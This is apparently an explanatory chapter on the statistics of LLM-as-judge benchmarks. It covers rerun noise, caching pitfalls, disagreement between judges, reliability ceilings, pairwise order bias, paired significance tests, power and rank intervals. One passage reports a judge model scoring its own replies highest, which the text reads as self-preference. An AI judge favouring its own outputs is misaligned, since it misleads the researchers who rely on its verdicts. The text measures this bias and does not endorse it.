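Rerunning a judge can improve its agreement with human judges when its random error is large. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three judges check whether summaries were consistent with the original articles. Taking the majority vote of three runs raised the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries) from 59.1% to 61.4%, from 69.8% to 72.3% and from 79.4% to 80.6%. Turning off sampling lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than about one standard deviation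 between single runs, though they write that it hurts accuracy.

Averaging a judge's repeated scores can't remove a consistent bias. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score student essays several times at temperature 0.7. Two scorings were enough to reach a common standard for consistency, but averaging more scorings didn't make the results more accurate when measured against human ratings. Some judges were much stricter than others, and they stayed just as strict however many times they scored an essay.

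### Failures that hide or mimic noise

A judge may appear perfectly consistent because the software returns a stored answer instead of scoring the reply again. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) sent requests through a gateway, a service that passes them on to several model providers. At first, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were exact copies from the gateway's cache, so the judge noise appeared to be zero. Anand discovered the problem by checking the identifier attached to each response. Identical text alone doesn't prove caching, because a judge at temperature 0 may generate the same text twice.

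Partial caching is harder to notice. If five of nine repeats are copies of the first answer, 15 of the 45 pairs of answers agree automatically, and the expected flip rate drops by a third. Ayyagari didn't disable caching, so the rates in that study may be too low, and by different amounts for different judges. Norman and colleagues disabled it and recommend at least three uncached reruns. If there is no setting to turn caching off, adding a random string to each request can prevent it, but this slightly changes the prompt.

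Judges can also fail to return a usable score. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, the software couldn't find a verdict in about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses, mostly because they hit the length limit before reaching one. Requiring a fixed output format raised the share of valid verdicts to at least 99.8% for every judge in the main study. Anand found that some reasoning models returned empty replies when the token limit left room only for the score. One judge dropped out of the panel this way without an error message.

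How the software handles missing scores can matter more than ordinary judge noise. Recording a single 8 as a zero lowers an MT-Bench score by 8/160, or 0.05. Dropping the item changes which dialogues count towards the score. Retrying is usually better, but it can introduce bias if some verdicts are more likely to come with long explanations that get cut off. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) allows up to three attempts per request for its judges, which include GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Reporting the number of failures and retries for each model under test would show whether they affect some models more than others.

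A judge may run at a temperature the researcher doesn't expect. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool didn't set a temperature for its judge, so the judge ran at the provider's default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, some borderline items had disagreement rates of up to about 50%. Setting the temperature to 0 helped, but one or two of seven borderline items still changed between pass and fail.

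Even an explicit temperature setting may have no effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a gateway that accepts a temperature of 0 for models that don't support it, then drops the setting without warning. DeepSeek's reasoning model also accepts the setting and ignores it. The study confirmed this with a test in which the same prompt, sent twice at temperature 0, produced two different derivations. The same check works for a judge if the researcher compares the full explanations, because different explanations can end in the same score.

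## Changing the judge or the scoring format

Rerunning one judge shows how consistent that judge is, but another judge might give different scores. To find out, researchers need to have several judges score the same saved replies.

### Strictness and preference

Suppose judge 1 gives model A an average of 8.0 and model B an average of 7.6. Judge 2 gives lower scores, which could happen in two ways:

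| | Judge 1 | Judge 2, equally strict with both | Judge 2, stricter with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.0 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Model B | 7.6 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

Judge 2 scores one point lower than Judge 1 on average in both cases. In the first, both models lose a point, so A keeps its lead of 0.4. In the second, A loses 1.4 points and B loses only 0.6, so B leads. The part of the judges' disagreement that varies by model is called the system-by-judge interaction, where a system is a model together with its prompt and settings. Each judge's overall average is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires each judge's average for each model.

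Judges can differ greatly in strictness. When Ayyagari had four judges rate ten models on MT-Bench, the average rating was 7.64 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 9.58 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores from two studies with different judges are therefore not comparable.

### Five judges on MT-Bench

Zhu and colleagues had five models judge one another's MT-Bench replies, and their own. Each column shows one judge's average scores:

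| Model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |

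The five judges ranked three different models first. Llama ranked Claude first, GPT-5.2 ranked itself first, and the other three ranked Gemini first, although Qwen's scores for Gemini and for itself are equal to two decimals. GPT-5.2 scored itself 0.47 points above Gemini, whereas the other four judges scored Gemini 0.11 to 0.19 points above GPT-5.2. This is consistent with self-preference, a tendency of judges to favour their own replies.

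Interaction also includes differences in how much of the scale a judge uses. Claude's averages run from 5.99 to 8.68, while Qwen's lie between 7.87 and 8.02. A judge that uses a narrow range may still rank the models correctly, but the gaps between their scores will differ from those of other judges.

On MindEval, four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval, so a correction for strictness derived from one benchmark may not work on another.

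Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. On Arena-Hard, Ayyagari found values between 0.42 and 0.87 for pairs of judges, compared with averages of 0.90 to 0.98 between reruns of the same judge. At 0.42, two judges disagree on the order of 13 of the 45 model pairs. Agreement between judges was higher on AlpacaEval 2, at 0.87 to 0.96. A length limit cut off some of the Arena-Hard replies, and the judges may have penalised those replies differently.

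### Why more dialogues are not enough

Anand calculated how this disagreement affects a benchmark's reliability. Nine judges each rated the replies of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) three times, on a scale from 0 to 5. The test items included 42 from MT-Bench. Six of the judges were current OpenAI and Anthropic models. The others were a deliberately weak model, an older model of the kind used in published work, and a copy of one of the six from a different provider.

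The analysis treats each rating as a sum:

rating = μ + s + i + j + si + sj + ij + sij + e

Here μ is the overall average, and s, i and j are the effects of the system, the dialogue and the judge. Combined letters are interactions, and e is the noise between judge reruns. If the same judges score two systems on the same dialogues, μ, i, j and ij are the same for both and cancel in the comparison. The variances of the other five terms determine how well the benchmark separates systems.

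| Variance | What it measures | Estimate on MT-Bench, nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| σ²_s | Differences between systems, averaged over dialogues and judges | 0.044 |
| σ²_si | Systems doing better on some dialogues than on others | 0.286 |
| σ²_sj | Judges favouring some systems over others | 0.029 |
| σ²_sij | Judges favouring a system on particular dialogues | 0.267 |
| σ²_e | Judge rerun noise | 0.12 |

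(The values for σ²_sj and σ²_e are worked back from other published results of the study. Generation noise falls under σ²_si, because most systems answered only once.)

With n_i dialogues, n_j judges and n_r scorings by each judge, the error variance of a system's score is

σ²_δ = σ²_si / n_i + σ²_sj / n_j + σ²_sij / (n_i n_j) + σ²_e / (n_i n_j n_r)

Reliability is the share of the variance between observed scores that comes from real differences between systems:

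reliability = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_δ)

Now set n_j = 1 and let the number of dialogues grow. Every term with n_i in its denominator shrinks towards zero, which leaves σ²_δ = σ²_sj. With one judge, reliability therefore approaches

σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

and cannot exceed it. If a judge likes one system's style, that preference recurs in every dialogue and never averages out. On MT-Bench, the ceiling is 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.029), or 0.60. The same estimates give the reliability of other designs with one scoring per reply:

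| Dialogues | One judge | Two judges | Five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 80 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| No limit | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Two judges scoring 80 dialogues are more reliable than one judge scoring any number of dialogues. Anand also combined judges into groups of two or three to test whether averaging k judges divides σ²_sj by k. The observed variance was 0.93 to 1.11 times the predicted value. The same model from a second provider hardly counts as another judge, since it added at most 5% of the disagreement found between different current models.

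Anand treats a reliability of 0.8 as adequate, which is a convention rather than a result of the analysis. At 0.8, the error variance is a quarter of the true variance between systems. If the errors and the systems' true scores are normally distributed, the measured scores put two randomly chosen systems in the wrong order about 15% of the time, compared with 22% at a reliability of 0.6. Mistakes are more frequent when the two systems are similar in quality.

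### The ceiling depends on the judges and the models

With all nine judges, MT-Bench's ceiling is 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.72. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rises to 0.80 (0.798 before rounding, just under the threshold), with an interval of 0.68 to 0.87. The ceiling also rises from 0.79 to 0.92 on Arena-Hard and from 0.71 to 0.83 on AlpacaEval 2.

The scores published by Zhu and colleagues show a similar pattern. For their table, the ceiling formula gives about 0.57 with all five judges and 0.77 without Qwen 2.5 7B as a judge. These estimates are rough because they rest on only five models.

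Anand reports that with 30 dialogues, a reliability of 0.8 on MT-Bench requires 25 judges drawn from a pool like the original nine, or five from a pool like the current six. With 25 judges, most of the remaining error comes from the small number of dialogues. The estimates above imply that with all 80 MT-Bench dialogues, five judges would be enough even from a pool like the original nine.

The choice of systems also matters, because differences between models are easy to detect when the set ranges from old, weak models to the latest ones. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the share of MT-Bench's score variance due to systems fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. In the table from Zhu and colleagues, the top three models' averages differ by no more than the judges' disagreement alone would produce, so the estimate of σ²_s for those three is zero.

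Prompt configurations also make the ceiling look higher. They account for 56% of the variance between systems on MT-Bench. When Anand treated the model alone as the thing being measured, the nine-judge ceiling dropped from 0.60 to 0.40.

### A different template for the same prompts

All of these ratings used a generic 0–5 rubric. Anand also ran MT-Bench prompts with the benchmark's own template, its 1–10 scale, and its GPT-4 reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. One judge returned too many empty replies under the longer prompts, so a fair comparison is limited to the 38 systems, 33 items and eight judges common to both versions.

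| | Generic rubric | MT-Bench's template |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance due to systems | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Single-judge ceiling | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 dialogues | 18 | 3 |

The new ceiling happens to match the earlier one for six current judges, but here the improvement comes from the template. The experiment changed the wording, scale and reference answers together, so it can't show which of them helped.

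The benefit may also vary between judges. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, a 2026 multilingual study, found that the prompting strategy explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, while its interaction with the judge explained 5.6%. Those figures describe score levels rather than reliability, but they are a reason to test a template with the judges that will use it.

### Asking which reply is better

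Pairwise scoring removes differences between judges in strictness and use of the scale, because the judge only picks a winner. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems against GPT-4o-mini on 24 items, twice in each order of presentation. Removing incomplete data left 11 systems and 19 items in the analysis of both orders together.

The single-judge ceiling was 0.986, with a 95% interval of 0.934 to 1.000. It was this high partly because the systems varied widely, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.4-mini, and won between 10% and 87% of their comparisons. Without the 2023 models, the estimates for the two orders were 0.954 and 0.974, with an interval extending down to 0.824.

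Anand points out that even the lower ends of these intervals exceed the pointwise ceilings of 0.60 to 0.80. But with six current judges, the pointwise ceiling on Arena-Hard was 0.92, which falls inside the wider interval. The two formats also had different sets of systems and judges. The experiment suggests that pairwise scoring is more reliable but doesn't show precisely by how much.

Judges can still disagree a lot about closely matched systems. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) used 4,000 single-turn comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous replies. The nine systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4, form 36 pairs. Five judges compared the replies in both orders, and the researchers checked each judge's ranking against the ranking from users' votes.

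| Judge | Kendall's tau with users' ranking | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 |

GPT-6 Luna differs from the users on 15 pairs and Claude Haiku 4.5 on only two, so the two models must disagree on at least 13. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its low agreement. But Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also differed from the users, both ranking Claude Opus 4 fourth instead of seventh. The votes record what users liked, so these differences don't show which ranking is more accurate.

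### The order of the two replies

Pairwise scoring, unlike pointwise scoring, can be biased by the order in which the judge sees the two replies. In Anand's experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply appeared first than when the same reply appeared second.

The size of this effect depends on the judge. Norman and colleagues showed MT-Bench pairs to 21 judges in both orders and measured how far the first reply's win rate was from 50%. If ties are rare, doubling that distance gives a figure comparable to Anand's. The doubled figure ranges from 0.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 38 points for Qwen 3 8B, with a median of 9.

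Some judges prefer the first reply and others the second. The 12 judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) mostly leaned towards the first, choosing the first reply in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second in 4.2%. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the first for only one.

If every system's reply appears first and the baseline's second, a constant order effect shifts all the win rates without changing the ranking, as a strict or lenient judge would, but an effect that varies between systems can change the ranking. Anand found that the first-place advantage had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems and reached 25 points for one system. But each system had only about 76 distinct comparisons in each order. If a fifth of the verdicts changed when the replies swapped places, chance alone would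 give a standard deviation of about 5 points.

Scoring every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the order effect from each system's win rate, but doubles the number of judgments. Han and Kim instead record a tie when the two orders give different winners. Both methods correct only for order. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that features added to distract the judge flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. Pairwise comparison can therefore make a judge easier to mislead, even when it is the more reliable format.

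### When the ceiling matters

The single-judge ceiling applies to claims about quality in general, where other competent judges would have been equally suitable. It doesn't apply to a claim about scores under one named judge, such as "model A scores higher than model B when Claude Opus 5 is the judge". That judge's preferences are then part of what the benchmark measures, so σ²_sj counts as signal instead of error:

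reliability under a named judge = (σ²_s + σ²_sj) / [σ²_s + σ²_sj + (σ²_si + σ²_sij + σ²_e) / n_i]

With the nine-judge estimates and 80 dialogues, this gives 0.90, compared with 0.54 for quality in general. The first figure approaches 1 as the number of dialogues grows. The narrower claim may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether a new version scores better under the company's usual judge, but a claim that a model is better at conversation needs evidence from more than one judge.

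A panel's average, however, is not necessarily the best measure of quality. If one judge is much more accurate than the others, its disagreement with them lowers the ceiling even though its ranking is the best. In Han and Kim's study, a majority vote of the five judges reached a tau of 0.78 with the users' ranking, while the two best individual judges reached 0.89. But the researchers could identify those judges only because they had human votes. Without such votes, there may be no good reason to prefer one judge's ranking, and the disagreement remains part of the uncertainty.

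Human raters also have a ceiling. Anand used ratings of summaries to compare how much different kinds of raters favoured particular systems. The ratios imply single-rater ceilings of about 0.88 to 0.93 for language models, 0.75 for experts and 0.60 for crowd workers.

### Biases that judges share

A bias that the whole panel shares stays hidden and can make a benchmark look more reliable. If every judge favours long replies, wordy systems score higher with all of them, and the analysis counts this as part of σ²_s. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the longer reply in 64.9% of comparisons, while humans chose it in 60.2% of the same ones.

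Detecting a bias that the judges share requires an outside standard. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

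If k judges make errors with an average correlation ρ, their average error rate is as precise as that of

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. The bracket is the same as for related turns in a dialogue. Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.39, or 2.6.

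Judges from different companies can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of replies with known preferences, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Independence is useful only if the judges are also accurate. Ten set-ups of small open models were equivalent to 3.75 independent judges on the same pairs, but their majority vote was right 60% of the time, compared with 93% for the three frontier judges.

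Some errors that judges appear to share may come from the user votes they are scored against. In Han and Kim's data, three judges all disagreed with the user's vote in 15.8% of the comparisons where each picked a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors were independent. Each comparison had only one vote, so a user with unusual taste would make all three judges look wrong.

A larger panel can also become more reliable without agreeing much more with experts. On the summaries, Anand went from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles, which raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96. Kendall's tau with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and was flat across the last four designs tested.

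## Testing whether two models differ and ranking several

Most readers of a benchmark want to know which model is better, so the difference between two models' scores matters most. When both models answer the same dialogues, that difference is usually more precise than one would estimate from their separate standard errors.

### Differences on the same dialogues

A paired comparison removes the difficulty that two models share, and how much this helps depends on the correlation between their scores.

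Take 80 dialogues as an example. Each model's dialogue scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.6. If the models had answered separate sets of 80 dialogues, the standard error of the difference would be

√(1.5² / 80 + 1.5² / 80) = 0.24

On the same dialogues, it is

√[(1.5² + 1.5² − 2 × 0.6 × 1.5 × 1.5) / 80] = √(1.8 / 80) = 0.15

A difference is significant at the 5% level if two equally good models would show a gap at least that large no more than 5% of the time. The gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors, which is about 0.29 with pairing and 0.46 without. Models tested on separate sets would need 200 dialogues each to match the precision of 80 shared dialogues.

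Subtracting B's score from A's on each dialogue and applying s / √n to the 80 differences gives the same standard error without calculating the correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation. In its fictional example, the model Dreadnought outscores the model Galleon on two of three tests, but only Galleon's 2.5-point lead on the third is statistically significant.

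Every test in this section treats the judge as fixed, so if the judge favours one model's style (the system-by-judge interaction), the test counts that preference as a real difference between the models.

### Ratings from 1 to 10

For ratings, the paired bootstrap gives an interval for the difference between models A and B. The researcher averages each model's ratings within each dialogue, subtracts B's average from A's, and resamples the 80 differences the same way as a single model's scores. If the 95% interval excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

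A permutation test gives a p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the models were interchangeable. In that case, each difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. The researcher randomly keeps or flips the sign of each of the 80 differences, averages them, and repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these averages at least as far from zero as the observed average.

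*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) recommends the paired bootstrap for graded scores. In simulations with 500 pass/fail questions, the bootstrap's false-positive rate stayed within 0.9 percentage points of the intended 5%. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small sets, bootstrap and normal intervals are too narrow for both single scores and paired pass/fail comparisons, while a Bayesian model of the paired results had close to the right coverage. For ratings on 80 dialogues, the bootstrap interval is only about 2% narrower than a t-interval on the differences, unless a few extreme differences dominate the data.

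The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a common choice for skewed data, but it replaces the score differences with their ranks. If A is slightly better than B on most dialogues but much worse on a few, the test may indicate that A is better even though B has the higher average.

### Pass or fail

McNemar's test compares two models on pass/fail results. Suppose they produce these results on 100 dialogues:

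| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 60 | 14 |
| A fails | 4 | 22 |

A passes 74 dialogues and B passes 64. On 82 dialogues they have the same result, which doesn't help to separate them. If the models were equally good, each of the other 18 would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. The exact test calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction:

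p = 2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 2¹⁸ = 0.031

The numbers in brackets count the ways B could win 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the 18. The difference is significant at the 5% level, but an unpaired test of 74% against 64% gives p = 0.12.

The size of the difference also needs an interval. Its standard error is √[(0.14 + 0.04 − 0.10²) / 100], or 4.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 18.1 points. Newcombe's interval, which combines the Wilson intervals of the two pass rates, runs from 1.7 to 18.2. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports the exact test and Newcombe's interval together.

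Only the dialogues on which the two models get different results count, so a small set can give a significant result if one model wins enough of them. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses an example with 20 problems, in which one method wins 8 and loses 1. The exact test gives p = 0.039. But if two models differ on five dialogues or fewer, the exact test can't reach the 5% level even when one model wins them all.

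The exact test is also stricter than its nominal 5% level. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false-positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, and found that it averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the two-sided p-value. This version detects real differences more often, and its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, although nothing guarantees this. Researchers should choose the version before they see the results, because the choice can decide whether a difference is significant. For a split of 12 to 4, the exact test gives p = 0.077 and mid-p gives 0.049.

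McNemar's test detects a net difference, so it can miss inconsistency when verdicts change in both directions. In *Calculation and rejection diverge*, Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items on its first run and 8 on a retest. It gave the same verdict on only 11 items, but 4 of the others went from rejected to not rejected and 3 went the other way, so p = 1.

The test needs a single result per model and dialogue. With five runs of each dialogue, the researcher can calculate each model's pass rate on every dialogue and apply the paired bootstrap to the differences.

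### Pairwise verdicts

A judge that picks winners should see every pair of replies in both orders. Model A's score on a dialogue is then the average of its two results, with 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. If A wins in both orders on 40 of 80 dialogues, B wins in both on 20, and each wins in one order on the other 20, A's win rate is 62.5%.

A bootstrap over the 80 dialogue scores gives an interval of about 53% to 72%, which excludes 50%. Treating the 160 verdicts as independent would make the interval about 17% too narrow. An exact test like McNemar's also works. It drops the 20 split dialogues and compares 40 wins with 20 losses, which gives p = 0.01.

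In a pilot study, Ayyagari compared Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in both orders, and the same model won every rerun. But those models differ clearly in strength, and the order is more likely to matter when two models are similarly strong.

When the judge compares each model with a fixed baseline instead of with each other, the difference on a dialogue is A's score against the baseline minus B's. Error bars for each model's win rate don't measure the noise in this difference. Wang points out that two similar models may both differ greatly from the baseline but hardly at all from each other, so the comparison between them is much less noisy than either comparison with the baseline.

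### Overlapping intervals and "no significant difference"

In the example with ratings, each model's 95% interval extends 0.33 on either side of its average. The intervals of two models overlap until their averages differ by 0.66, but a paired test is significant once the averages differ by 0.29. Models that score 7.9 and 7.5 have overlapping intervals, 7.57 to 8.23 and 7.17 to 7.83, but the paired p-value is 0.008.

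Concluding that a difference isn't significant because two confidence intervals overlap is a common mistake, according to *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, however, p is below 5%, as *Measuring Coverage in MNCH* notes for health surveys.

Narrower intervals can make the visual check for overlap work when samples are independent. In simulations, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that overlap between 84% intervals best matches a 5% test. When samples are paired, the right level depends on the correlation, so no single level works for every pair of models on a leaderboard. In the example, it would be about 62%.

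A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equal. If model A leads model B by 0.2 points, the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.49, so A could be nearly half a point better or slightly worse.

Evidence that two models perform equally well requires a margin, chosen in advance, within which a difference wouldn't matter. If the margin is 0.3, the usual equivalence test requires the 90% interval for the difference to lie entirely between −0.3 and 0.3. The 90% interval extends 0.25 on either side of the observed gap, so the gap would have to be about 0.05 or less.

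### Estimating the noise from someone else's table

Published tables rarely include the results for each dialogue. For pass/fail tests, Wang gives a rule of thumb: the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score,

SE(A − B) ≈ √(p(1 − p) / n)

The rule follows from Wang's even split of a single model's variance, p(1 − p), between dialogue noise and generation noise. If the same questions are hard for both models, pairing removes the dialogue noise. Each model's generation noise still contributes half of p(1 − p), so the variance of the difference is p(1 − p).

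For a model that passes 74 of 100 dialogues, the rule gives a standard error of 4.4 points, close to the 4.1 from the full McNemar table. A second model would need to score about 9 points lower for the difference to be significant. For the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, Wang estimates that the difference must be about 8 points with pairing and 12 without, at 50% accuracy.

The rule has several limits:

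- Wang tested it only on answers marked right or wrong. For ratings, it would amount to assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which may be too high or too low.
- It describes one answer per question. Averaging several runs reduces the noise, and on HumanEval can bring the required gap down to 2–4 points.
- It assumes models of similar strength. Wang's plots leave out pairs more than five standard errors apart.
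- On multiple-choice tests where models score near chance, the noise is closer to that of independent results, about 1.4 times as large.
- It ignores groups of related questions.

### Power and the minimum detectable difference

Power is the probability that a test will find a difference of a given size if it exists. Suppose A's true lead is 0.2 points. With 80 dialogues, the observed lead varies around 0.2 with a standard error of 0.15 and exceeds 0.29 only about 27% of the time, which is the test's power.

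Low power also inflates the leads that reach significance. An observed lead must be at least 0.29 to be significant, and significant leads average about 0.39, nearly twice the true lead. A paper that reports only its significant results would therefore exaggerate the improvement.

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a design will find with a chosen power, usually 80%. It is larger than the significance threshold, because a model whose true lead is exactly 0.29 would fall short of the threshold half the time. Another 0.84 standard errors raises the power to 80%:

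minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × s_d / √n

Here s_d is the standard deviation of the paired differences. In the example, s_d is √1.8, or 1.34, so 80 dialogues can detect a difference of 0.42 points. Solving for n gives the number of dialogues needed to detect a difference δ:

n = (2.80 × s_d / δ)²

Detecting 0.2 points takes about 350 dialogues, more than four times as many as MT-Bench has. The minimum detectable difference also depends strongly on the correlation between the two models' scores:

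| Dialogues | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 350 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

For pass/fail results, Wang's rule can supply the standard error. At a pass rate of 70%, 100 dialogues can detect a difference of about 13 points, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 660. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* covers a less noisy case, with continuous scores between 0 and 1 and no generation noise. Even then, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and the paper suggests that new tests have at least 1,000.

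Online calculators can give half the required sample size. Kotawala tried five tools on a comparison of 65% with 60% at a correlation of 0.3, which requires 1,028 questions. Three of them, including the widely used G*Power, return the sample size per group for two separate groups. Multiplying that by 1 − 0.3 to correct for pairing gives only 515, which is too few because a paired difference contains the variance of both models.

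The difference δ should be one that would matter in practice, and s_d should come from a pilot study or an earlier test. Power calculated from the observed gap follows directly from the p-value, so it adds no evidence about whether the gap is real, but it can show how large the benchmark should have been. Kotawala notes that the 2024 models Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions. The ordinary McNemar test gives p = 0.049, but detecting a true gap of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

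### Many comparisons and the luck of the winner

Ten models form 45 pairs, and 34 models form 561. Suppose ten models are equally good, with the same standard deviation and correlations as before. If a researcher tests every pair at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one "significant" difference is about 63%.

The top model in a ranking usually got there partly by luck. If ten equally good models were tested on 80 dialogues, the highest score would typically be about 0.16 points above the average of the ten and about 0.33 above the lowest. That 0.33 gap is larger than the 0.29 needed to show a difference in a single planned comparison. On a new set of dialogues, the winner would on average score no higher than the others.

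Holm's method corrects for the number of tests. It sorts the 45 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The chance of reporting any false difference then stays at or below 5%, however the tests are related.

The correction makes differences harder to detect. In the example, the largest gap must reach 0.49 instead of 0.29 to pass the first step. Detecting a difference of 0.2 with 80% power at the corrected significance level takes about 760 dialogues instead of 350.

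With fewer planned comparisons, a smaller gap can be significant. A developer who only compares a new model with nine existing ones runs nine tests, and the largest gap must reach 0.42. The developer must choose the comparisons before seeing the results, because choosing the most promising pairs afterwards brings back the original problem. *Calculation and rejection diverge* reports Holm's correction both for the 28 tests planned in writing before the main data collection and for all 40 tests.

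### Rank intervals

A rank interval gives the positions a model could plausibly hold. The calculation starts from pairs that are statistically resolved, the term *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses when the interval for the difference excludes zero. With K models and 1 as the top rank,

best possible rank = 1 + number of models significantly better

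worst possible rank = K − number of models significantly worse

Resampling the dialogues jointly for all models gives a threshold that accounts for every pair at once:

1. Make a table with one row per dialogue and one column per model, containing the dialogue averages.
2. Draw 80 rows with replacement, keeping each row whole so that all models face the same resampled dialogues.
3. For each pair of models, take the difference in average score in the resample, subtract the difference in the original data, and divide by the pair's standard error. Record the largest absolute value over all pairs.
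4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the threshold c.
5. Count a pair as resolved if its observed difference exceeds c standard errors, then calculate the rank intervals.

If five models each have the standard deviation and correlations of the earlier example, the threshold c is about 2.73, so a gap has to exceed 0.41.

| Model | Score | Significantly better models | Significantly worse models | Rank interval |
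|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.40 | none | D, E | 1–3 |
| B | 8.30 | none | D, E | 1–3 |
| C | 8.05 | none | E | 1–4 |
| D | 7.70 | A, B | E | 3–4 |
| E | 7.20 | A, B, C, D | none | 5 |

Without the correction for multiple comparisons, A's interval would be 1–2 and D would appear to be fourth for certain.

Bootstrap rank intervals, which rank the models in every resample and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks, fail when models are tied. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, simulated sets of 10 and 30 models and found that these intervals covered the true ranks only 66% of the time when there were ties, compared with 98% for intervals based on pairwise tests. If all ten models are equal, any of them could hold any rank. But the resamples are centred on the observed scores, so a model that was lucky in the original data stays near the top in most of them.

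Ayyagari uses resampling more narrowly, to measure how often each model still outscores the one ranked just below it. If the order holds in fewer than 95% of resamples, Ayyagari treats the two models as indistinguishable. This threshold is fairly lenient because the leader is picked from the same data, so two equal models would pass as different about 10% of the time. Raising the threshold to 97.5% reduces this to 5%, and in Ayyagari's data it changed the result for at most one pair per judge.

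A rank interval's coverage guarantee can apply to a single model or to all the models jointly. An interval that is right 95% of the time for a model named in advance may not be right that often for whichever model finishes first, because picking the top scorer favours lucky results. The joint procedure above covers all the ranks at once, so it remains valid after such a choice, but its intervals are wider.

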